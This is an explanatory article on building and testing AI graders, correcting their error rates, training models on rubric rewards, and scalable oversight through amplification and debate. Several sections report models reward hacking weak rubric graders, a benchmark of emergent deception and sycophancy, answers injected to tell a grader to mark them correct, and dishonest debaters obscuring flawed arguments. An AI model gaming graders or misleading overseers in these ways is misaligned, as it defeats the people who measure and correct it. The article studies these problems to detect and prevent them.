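A random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of outputs are refusals, a random gold set of 400 will include about eight, too few to show whether the grader recognizes them. Sorting the outputs into groups first and labeling a set number from each works better.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this to choose graders for EMERGE, a benchmark of emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated requests. EMERGE measures eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A grader scores each response from 0 to 100, and responses scoring below 30 count as misaligned.

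One person labeled 425 responses from an earlier run, drawn from seven groups:

| Group | Responses available | Responses labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusals | 1,924 | 31 |
| Score hard to read but recoverable | 20,935 | 41 |
| No usable score | 1,433 | 33 |
| Incoherent responses | 25,623 | 80 |
| Two earlier graders disagreed most | 17,403 | 80 |
| Both earlier graders found the response aligned | 73,790 | 80 |
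| Both earlier graders found it misaligned | 48,075 | 80 |

A refusal was about 15 times as likely to enter the gold set as a response that both earlier graders found aligned. Error rates from this set therefore describe ordinary responses only if each label is weighted by the number of responses it represents. In the part of the gold set used to choose graders, this weighting reduced the precision of about 185 labels to that of about 35. Another 62,802 responses, a quarter of the total, fell into none of the seven groups, and nobody labeled them.

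The table shows four of the candidates. Domingues and colleagues relied on the unweighted kappa because the weighted one was too imprecise to tell the graders apart.

| Grader | Kappa with the human labels | 95% confidence interval | Weighted kappa | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.740 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.585 | Run locally |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.678 | 0.58–0.78 | 0.568 | $1.00 |
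| GPT-4o | 0.628 | 0.52–0.73 | 0.620 | $1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.624 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.525 | $0.20 |

EMERGE uses two graders from different companies, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 scored 0.057 higher than GPT-4.1 mini in a direct comparison, but the interval ran from −0.050 to 0.166, so the labels weren't enough to tell which was better. GPT-4.1 mini cost a fifth as much, which made it affordable to have both graders score all of the roughly 5 million responses. Newer OpenAI models weren't candidates because their APIs don't return all the token probabilities that EMERGE uses to calculate scores.

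The researchers also tested three rules for combining the two graders' scores into one verdict. A rule's coverage is the share of responses for which it gives a verdict.

| Rule for calling a response misaligned | Kappa with the human labels | Weighted kappa | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's score is below 30 | 0.740 | 0.585 | 100% |
| The average score is below 30 | 0.729 | 0.582 | 96.7% |
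| Both scores are below 30 | 0.706 | 0.597 | 100% |
| Either score is below 30 | 0.660 | 0.547 | 100% |

No combination beat Llama alone on the unweighted measure. For its results, EMERGE calculates how much training changed each model's behavior according to each grader and averages the two changes, instead of using any of these rules. The second grader is therefore most useful as a check, and both graders ranked the eight tested models in the same order.

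### Add answers with known scores

Some test answers take almost no work to label because the correct score is obvious. A blank answer should get zero and the official answer full marks, as in Lin's experiment with exam questions. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) replaced students' science answers with fixed phrases, such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. The grader, Qwen 2.5-72B, rejected more than 90% of these answers in every group. In some of the failures, the whole answer was the word "solution", and the grader filled in a correct explanation from the reference answer it had been given. Blank answers are therefore worth testing even when the grader has a key.

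These tests cover only the extremes. To test the middle of the scale, developers can take a complete answer and remove one required point, so that they know which checklist item should fail. If a grader compares two responses, developers can check whether order affects its choice by showing it each pair in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini strongly favored whichever response came second. Finding the top-ranked items cost less with a cheap grader corrected for this kind of bias than with a frontier grader.

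### Count errors in each direction and for each kind of item

Sensitivity and specificity together describe a pass-or-fail grader better than overall accuracy does. Sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, yet it is 90% accurate if 90% of the answers are good.

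Both numbers can differ greatly between kinds of item. On the EMERGE labels held back for a final test, the two graders' average kappas with the human were 0.59 and 0.60. For hallucination they were 0.71 and 0.89, but for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons both were 0.30, with intervals that included zero. Each kind of behavior had only about 22 labels, so even large differences are uncertain. If a grader's specificity is 0.80, a test on 20 bad answers measures it to within about 18 percentage points. With 100 bad answers the margin is about 8 points, and with 400 it is about 4.

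The two EMERGE graders agreed with each other more closely (0.80) than either did with the human. The gold set contains more hard cases than the full set of responses, which may explain part of the gap, but graders that share errors would produce the same pattern.

### Repeat the grading

Grading the same answers several times shows how much of the error is random. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and kept a verdict only if enough of the runs agreed. For right-or-wrong verdicts, requiring more agreement raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% but cut the share of answers that received a verdict from 98.2% to 85.6%. These figures imply that the grader was right on only about 52% of the answers removed, which is close to chance. It was still wrong on almost a fifth of the answers where its runs nearly always agreed, and more runs wouldn't fix those errors.

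Verdicts can also be unstable because of what the grader is shown. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a model grade spreadsheets that contained formulas but not their calculated results. Across three gradings, 16.5% of the verdicts changed at least once. This fell to 9.1% when the researchers used Excel to calculate the results before grading. In one spreadsheet, a model had recorded a bond's entire final payment of $15,900 as interest. The grader gave the spreadsheet 4 out of 4 without the calculated results, but with them it identified the error and gave 2.7.

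### Test the rubric as well

A good grader can't make up for a bad rubric. Hasanbeig and colleagues test a rubric by applying it to several attempts at the same task and looking for patterns in the verdicts.

| Defect in the rubric | Sign in the verdicts |
|---|---|
| A criterion is unfair | Good attempts fail it |
| A criterion is missing | Attempts that differ in an important way get the same verdicts |
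| A criterion doesn't separate attempts | All attempts pass it, or all fail it |
| A criterion is too vague to check | Repeated gradings of one attempt give different verdicts |

Suppose a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet and wants the other sheets left unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which won't update if the data change. If both get full marks, the rubric is missing a criterion. A third attempt restyles a heading on another sheet. If graders disagree about whether that counts as a change, the criterion about other sheets is too vague. A criterion that every attempt passes may still be worth keeping, such as a safety requirement.

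With RubricCraft's rubrics, a grader passed 29.5% of 312 wrong outputs and failed none of 190 correct ones. With rubrics that a model wrote from only the task and the original spreadsheet, the same grader passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs and failed 2.6% of the correct ones. RubricCraft's first drafts did about as well as its final versions, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from finding and repairing defects in the rubrics. The model that wrote those drafts had seen how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original, while the model that wrote the other rubrics hadn't. As with RocketEval's checklists, the rubric seems to have helped mainly by giving the grader knowledge.

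Repairs based on attempts by three models revealed other problems. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also found that the reference spreadsheet was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. But a key may still be right when several strong models disagree with it, since some of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

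### Correct the pass rate

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 60% of a system's answers. Some of those passes are mistakes, and some good answers are missing from them. If θ is the true share of good answers, then:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the good answers that pass, and the second is the bad answers that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives:

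θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this grader, θ = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53. The raw score was about 7 percentage points too high.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this 1978 formula to AI graders and point out that the same grader can overstate or understate a system's accuracy. The observed rate is correct only when θ equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 80% here. It is too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it, so a system that is right 95% of the time would score 91%.

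The corrected figure is less certain than it looks because the grader's error rates are themselves estimates:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of graded answers, q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the gold set. With 1,000 graded answers and a gold set of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 60%. Grading a million answers would only narrow it to between 48% and 59%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the gold set. In this example, the largest part comes from specificity, so extra labels would help most on bad answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

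The correction works even if the gold set has a different share of good answers from the material being graded, but the grader's sensitivity and specificity must be the same on both. A gold set full of hard cases breaks this condition unless the labels are weighted. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adapts the correction for graders whose error rates vary between groups of outputs.

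### Two systems can swap places

The grader's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. For example, it may catch fewer of system B's wrong answers than system A's because B's are more fluent.

| System | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 72.5% |
| B | 65% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 75.8% |

System A is better, but B gets the higher score. Correcting both scores with A's error rates makes this worse, giving A 70% and B 74%. Applying the same correction to every system cannot change their order, because it only shifts and stretches the scale. To get the order right, each system needs its own gold labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns for this reason that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one.

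A grader can agree with experts on most answers and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader that agrees with experts 95% of the time could score one system 5 percentage points too high and another 5 points too low. Its ranking is therefore certain to be right only for systems more than 10 points apart.

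They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a grader answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks other systems against its own answers. If those systems correctly answer every question the grader gets right, plus some it gets wrong, each additional correct answer contradicts the grader and loses a mark, so the best system ranks last.

Graders should be tested on pairs of systems that are close in ability, because real systems often are. *The Progress Illusion*, by Xu, Gaur and colleagues, found that AI graders correlated weakly with human judgments when the systems performed similarly.

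### Combine cheap grades with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct an average. Suppose the cheap grader passes 60% of 10,000 answers, and experts label 200 other answers chosen at random from the same system. On those 200, the cheap grader passes 61% and the experts pass 54%. The grader is therefore about 7 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 60% − 7% = 53%. In general:

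estimate = average cheap grade on the unlabeled answers + average of (expert grade − cheap grade) on the labeled answers

The method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it also works for numerical scores. The large set of cheap grades reduces random error, while the expert-labeled sample removes the bias. A refined version gives the cheap grades less weight when they are poor. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the expert labels alone.

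How many expert labels this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the cheap and expert grades:

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A gain of 2 means that 200 expert labels combined with cheap grades give as precise an estimate as 400 expert labels alone. The next table applies the formula to the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80.

| True pass rate of the graded system | Grader's agreement with experts | Largest possible gain |
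|---|---|---|
| 53% | 88% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 92% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 94% | 1.5 |

As the system improves, the grader agrees with experts more often but saves fewer expert labels. In the last row, the system is wrong on 5% of questions, and the grader misjudges almost 6% of the answers. The grader's mistakes outnumber the failures it is supposed to find, so experts have to label many answers to measure those mistakes.

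Dorner and colleagues proved that if a grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the system it grades, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5 and the gain can't exceed 2. No unbiased method based on pass-or-fail grades and a random sample of expert labels can do better, however many grades it uses. A project that would need 1,000 expert labels without a grader still needs at least 500 with such a grader.

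The gains in their experiments were often smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gains stayed below 2 unless a leading model graded a much weaker one. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the gain was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

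The limit assumes that grading is about as hard as answering. If a grader makes only half as many mistakes as the system, the possible gain from prediction-powered inference rises to 4. Simplifying the grading task can therefore save expert labels even when the grader is the weaker model. A reference answer would make grading easier, but producing one for the hardest questions may take as much expert work as the labels it saves.

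### Send uncertain items to a stronger grader

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which models compare two responses and predict which one people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and the system uses a stronger one only when the cheap model has low confidence. If even the strongest model has low confidence, the system gives no verdict.

This requires a good measure of confidence, and a model's own probabilities can be a poor one. On one set of comparisons, when people agreed with one of Mistral-7B's verdicts and rejected another, the model was more confident in the first only 45.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model examples of human preferences, asked for a verdict, and repeated this with different examples. Averaging the resulting probabilities raised the figure to 63.2%.

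They then used 500 human labels to decide how confident each model must be. They started from a very strict threshold and lowered it as long as a cautious estimate of disagreement with people stayed within the chosen limit. The table shows results on Chatbot Arena comparisons with a target of 80% agreement. Costs are relative to using GPT-4 once on every pair.

| Models, from first to last | Agreement with people | Pairs with a verdict | Relative cost |
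|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 only | 77.8% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.126 |

Both sequences reached the target in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the 90% the method guarantees. In a separate test, the method also met its targets when the gold set and the test set contained responses from different chatbots.

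The savings are smaller than they look because GPT-4 judged every pair, while the sequences left out 22% to 32% of them, including many of the hardest. If people have to judge those pairs, their time will probably cost far more than the model calls. People also agreed with one another less on the omitted pairs, so one person's judgment may not be enough.

A higher agreement target costs more. At 85% agreement, the sequence ending in GPT-4 judged 60.9% of pairs at 0.655 times the cost of using GPT-4 once on every pair. Repeating each judgment with five sets of examples raised the share of pairs judged to only 63.2%, at 2.849 times that same baseline cost.

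The method also assumes that people disagree with a grader less often when it is more confident. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that this assumption can fail and trains a separate model to estimate confidence. Even a good estimate will miss some confident mistakes, and a stronger grader may make the same ones, as happened with Jev's most confident errors. People therefore need to check a random sample of confident verdicts too. They can also use that sample to correct the average score, whereas labels from uncertain items alone would make the grader look worse than it is.

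## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a checklist?

Models trained to satisfy checklists usually get better at satisfying them, and in two 2025 experiments they also improved on several other tests. In two 2026 experiments, though, checklist scores kept rising while other measures of quality stalled or fell. A stronger grader reduced this problem but didn't remove it, because part of the problem came from the checklists themselves and from adding up the scores for their items.

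A grader can be good enough to measure a model but too weak to train it. When a grader measures a fixed model, its mistakes affect only the answers that trigger them. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that scored highly by mistake, so a rare grading error can become frequent. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. The model doesn't have to intend to fool the grader, since training reinforces whatever scored well. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues showed the effect in 2023 with learned reward models. Past a certain point, further training lowered the score from a more trusted reward model.

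### From verdicts to an update

The usual reward is the weighted share of items that a response passes:

reward = (total weight of the items passed) / (total weight of all items)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) gives essential checklist items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about Earth's seasons, and the checklist has one item of each kind.

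| Response | Tilt causes the seasons (1.0) | Hemispheres have opposite seasons (0.7) | Summer days are longer (0.3) | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | +0.425 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.65 | +0.075 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 0.50 | −0.075 |
| D | No | No | Yes | 0.15 | −0.425 |

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.575, from each response's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the model more likely to produce responses with positive results and less likely to produce those with negative results.

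Suppose response D mentions the tilt but attributes the seasons to distance from the Sun, and a weak grader still passes it on the first item. D's reward rises to 0.65 and the average to 0.70. D is then 0.05 below average, while C is 0.20 below, so training will discourage the short, correct response C more than the wrong response D.

### The first results were good

Gunjal and colleagues had strong models use reference answers to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o mini as the grader. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on the same grader's overall scores without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain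 on that test, unlike the gain on GPQA-Diamond, could come from answers that merely suited this grader.

They also varied the grader while keeping the medical rubrics the same. The table shows the score of the model that each grader trained.

| Grader used in training | With the rubric | Without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
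| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped the smallest grader most, as request-specific checklists did in grading, but the range across graders narrowed only from 3.4 to 2.9 points. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave one score, so this test doesn't show how well small graders would do if they scored each item separately.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger grader, Qwen2.5-72B. It scored two responses to each request on every checklist item, 25 times per item, and small programs checked the items that code could verify. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring response. The model improved on all five benchmarks. Its InFoBench score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%, and the share of its FollowBench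 responses that met every requirement rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with the same grader but no checklist lowered both figures. Grading took about four days on eight high-end GPUs.

Their results also show that a grader's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader can pick the better of two responses, the reward model Skywork-27B was right on 98.1% of reasoning pairs and the checklist method on 88.5%. But training with Skywork made the model worse on two of the three instruction-following benchmarks. On both benchmarks of general requests, training with Skywork worked better than training with the checklist.

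In early attempts, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues dealt with this by adding one item to every checklist that requires the response to address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

### The same rubrics with a weaker grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of grader strength in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same rubrics and settings, and changed only the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the responses. They counted a rubric item as wrongly credited if the training grader newly credited it but all three panel models rejected it.

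| | Weak grader (GPT-4o mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that was wrong, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that was wrong, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
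| HealthBench score of the medical model | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

An agreement rate of 82.9% might be acceptable for comparing models. Before training, only 10.3% of the weak grader's medical verdicts were passes that the panel would not have given. By the end of training, these mistaken passes made up about two thirds of the new credit it gave. The score the weak grader gave the model rose throughout training, while the panel's score leveled off.

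Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so it isn't limited to small models. The panel might make some of the same errors as the training graders, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training condition only once.

They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap stopped closing within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not have shown when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks more directly by regrading responses with a stronger model every 20 steps. It tracks the share of items that the training grader passes and the stronger one rejects.

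### When the grader is strong and the quality still falls

A strong grader can apply an incomplete rubric correctly. In the medical run with the strong grader, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

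Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics left out. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that forbid something, or require the grader to check whether a statement is true, carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence items that responses satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

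*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the item scores. A response that lacks the most important advice can make up the lost points with several easy items. In a check before training, deleting the key recommendation from medical answers lowered the average reward by only 0.9 points out of 100.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in several ways and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The coverage score uses criteria written for the particular conversation, the kind that training rewards. The appropriateness score uses general physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

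| How verdicts became a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Items added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum of the item scores raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Shortening the answers hardly helped, but combining the same items differently did. Giving one overall score based on all the items worked about as well as the most elaborate method, and Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results with a single score. For training, then, it can help to split the standard into items but still give one overall score.

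The best method recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. It still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can raise the reward. The size of the loss is uncertain, because in Han and Kim's test AI graders agreed only weakly on general medical criteria of this kind. But two models that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

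### RAR²: drop items whose verdicts are mostly noise

Some of the trouble comes from checklist items that the grader scores inconsistently. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) grades each item five times on each of 16 responses to a prompt. An item is useful for training only if its scores differ across responses by more than the grader's inconsistency would produce.

Suppose four responses are each graded five times on every checklist item. If they pass one item 5, 5, 0 and 0 times, that item clearly separates the first two from the last two. If they pass another item 3, 2, 3 and 2 times, the differences are no larger than coin flips would usually produce, but ordinary training would still treat them as real.

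RAR² measures this with the intraclass correlation for the average of an item's five verdicts:

reliability = 5r / (1 + 4r)

Here r is the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response. Reliability reaches one half when r is 1/6. RAR² estimates the probability that an item's reliability is at least one half, and drops the item for all 16 responses if that probability is below 55%. It exempts items that have very high weights or too little evidence to judge. The reward is the weighted score on the remaining items.

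Using RAR² instead of all checklist items raised the average score on five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The comparison method also graded every item five times, so the extra grading doesn't explain the gain. Dropping the same share of items at random made results worse, as did a stricter threshold of 70%, which removed a quarter of the HealthBench items. Compared with the best alternative method, RAR² helped most when the grader used little reasoning, which suggests that weak graders benefit most.

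Experts also checked verdicts on professional questions from *PRBench*. For RAR², they could mark an item as inapplicable, meaning it shouldn't count for that response, and dropping such an item counted as agreement.

| Grader | Agreement with experts, all items | Agreement with experts, RAR² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.2% | 95.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.6% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.9% | 96.6% |
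| Hy4 preview | 75.4% | 98.2% |

These gains look too large for the method to explain. With GPT-OSS-120B, RAR² dropped 15% of the verdicts, yet confusions between pass and fail fell from 27.8% of all verdicts to 1.8%. Even if every dropped verdict had been such a confusion, almost 13% would remain. Experts also passed a different share of the same items depending on the grader, so their labels may not have been independent of the verdicts they were checking.

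A blind comparison gives better evidence. On HealthBench, experts preferred the RAR² model's answer in 72 of 100 pairs and the answer of the model trained on all items in 9. On PRBench, the counts were 79 and 18 of 100. The experts didn't compare either model with the untrained one, so training with RAR² could still lower quality in the way the two earlier experiments found.

RAR² also can't detect an error that the grader makes every time. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from the grader's output, its verdicts became more stable, but agreement with experts fell by more than 15% compared with high-effort grading.

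### Item response theory: weight items by what they reveal

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. A test question that everyone answers correctly says little about who is the best student, and the same is true of a checklist item that every response passes. Their model gives each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the item separates good responses from poor ones. For a response of quality z:

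chance of passing = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the item's wording, and is updated with new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a response's verdicts, with a mild pull toward the average. Two responses with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

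The amount that an item reveals about quality is:

information = a² × h² / [P × (1 − P)]

P is the chance of passing, and h is the height of the normal curve at a × (z − b). With a = 1, an item that a response has a 50% chance of passing gives 0.64 units of information, and one with a 98% chance gives 0.12. Grading the more informative items first can therefore save work. On responses from trained models, this order left 21% of items ungraded, and the resulting training signal still had a 95% correlation with the signal from full grading. Choosing items at random left only 10% ungraded.

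The training gains were smaller and less consistent. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average share of items satisfied was 75.1%, compared with 73.4% when training added up points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. On Qwen3.5-4B, the method with half the items graded nearly matched ordinary training with all items graded, and each training step took about a quarter less time. Each condition had a single training run.

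These are rubric scores, so they can't show whether quality also rose. In both experiments where quality fell, trained models wrote much longer answers, so it is encouraging that these responses were shorter than with ordinary training in every test. However, when Yazdani and colleagues added artificial errors to the verdicts, their method coped better than simple scoring with errors concentrated on a few items, but worse with a grader that was too lenient toward long answers.

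The method also assumes that every item measures the same quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some aspects of a rubric systematically fell as the total rose, a trade-off that a single quality score can hide.

### Which items hold up

No experiment trained models on one kind of item at a time, so the evidence is indirect.

| Kind of item | What happened in training |
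|---|---|
| Requires the response to mention something | Scores rose easily, often without a matching rise in quality |
| Requires a specific result or derivation | Naming the topic earned nothing, but appropriateness still fell |
| Contains several requirements | Graders often gave credit when one was missing |
| Forbids something or requires a true statement | Little improvement, and little weight in most rubrics |
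| Gets different verdicts when regraded | Dropping such items improved results |
| Can be checked by a program | Mixed results |

Checklist items seem to work worst when they reward merely mentioning something. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding up items lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, where naming something without analyzing it earned the most credit. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science, where many items require derivations, and by 7.1 in dialogue. It rose by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers don't know why.

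Checking responses with programs rules out overly generous readings of vague wording, but it didn't always improve results. On FollowBench, adding program checks raised one model's share of fully correct responses from 73.8% to 75.3% and lowered another's from 55.3% to 51.7%.

Grouping several requirements into one all-or-nothing item makes it harder for a model to earn points from easy requirements alone, but the grader must then notice when any one of them is missing. Failing to notice this was the most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, accounting for 32.9% of wrongly credited items, and the strong grader made it in about the same proportion as the weak one. The grader could instead judge each requirement separately and leave a program to apply the all-or-nothing rule, but then one wrong "no" would remove the credit for the whole group.

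Items that forbid something are hard to write well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written items about common mistakes, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that whoever writes such items must be able to predict the model's mistakes, which keep changing as it trains.

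## Can splitting judgments let weak overseers supervise stronger systems?

Splitting a judgment can help weak overseers when it leads them to a small claim they can check themselves, but the results so far are mixed. In recent tests, some weak judges gained nothing from hearing a critic, and people given a list of points to check judged an AI's answers no better than people without one. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the partial judgments when all the evidence might be wrong for the same reason.

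The hope is that a judgment too hard for an overseer can be split into easier parts, that the overseer will judge those parts correctly, and that the answers will combine into a correct verdict. Checklists and claim extraction rest on the same hope, but in most experiments with them, someone already knew the right answer or could look it up. Scalable oversight has to work when the system under review can answer questions that none of its graders can.

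### Three ways to split a judgment

Researchers proposed three main methods in 2018, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose an AI system writes a large change to a company's payroll software. The change miscalculates some overtime payments because it relies on a library function that works differently in the older version the company runs. The overseer is a programmer who can check individual facts about the code but can't review the whole change.

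Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification. The programmer puts narrow questions to many copies of an AI assistant, such as what each function does, which libraries it calls and which versions the company runs. A copy can split its question further and pass the parts to other copies. The programmer then combines the answers into a verdict. Developers train a new assistant to give such verdicts directly, and the programmer uses its copies to judge something harder. This catches the payroll error only if someone thinks to ask about versions.

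In recursive reward modeling, from Jan Leike and colleagues, the programmer grades the change with help from specialized AI models, which developers have already trained on easier tasks that people could grade. One model might search for time sheets that produce wrong payments, and another might compare the documentation with the installed software. If these helpers miss the overtime error, it goes undetected. The programmer's grades train a reward model, which predicts how the programmer would grade other changes and supplies the reward for training the coding system.

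Debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, adds an opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a code review much like this one. The opponent, a second AI system, claims that a function returns the wrong payment for a particular time sheet. The first system defends the result by tracing the calculation step by step. The opponent disputes the step that calls the library, the first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs an older version. The programmer can look up the installed version and decide which system is right without reading the rest of the change.

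In amplification, the overseer and the assistants decide which questions to ask. In debate, an opponent looks for the weakest point in the argument, so the judge only has to check that point. If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes five levels deep, the full argument has 100,000 smallest claims, and the judge checks one of them. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

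In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found several tricks that let a dishonest debater win, and changed the rules to prevent them. A debater could mislead the judge with a set of claims that were each true, so the new rules let the opponent challenge what the claims implied together. A debater could also say something ambiguous and later choose the most convenient meaning, so the new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know where the argument went next.

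They had no remedy for what they call the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step contains the error. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is the product of two primes but haven't factored. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that at least one of those claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor, and splitting each range into smaller ones doesn't help.

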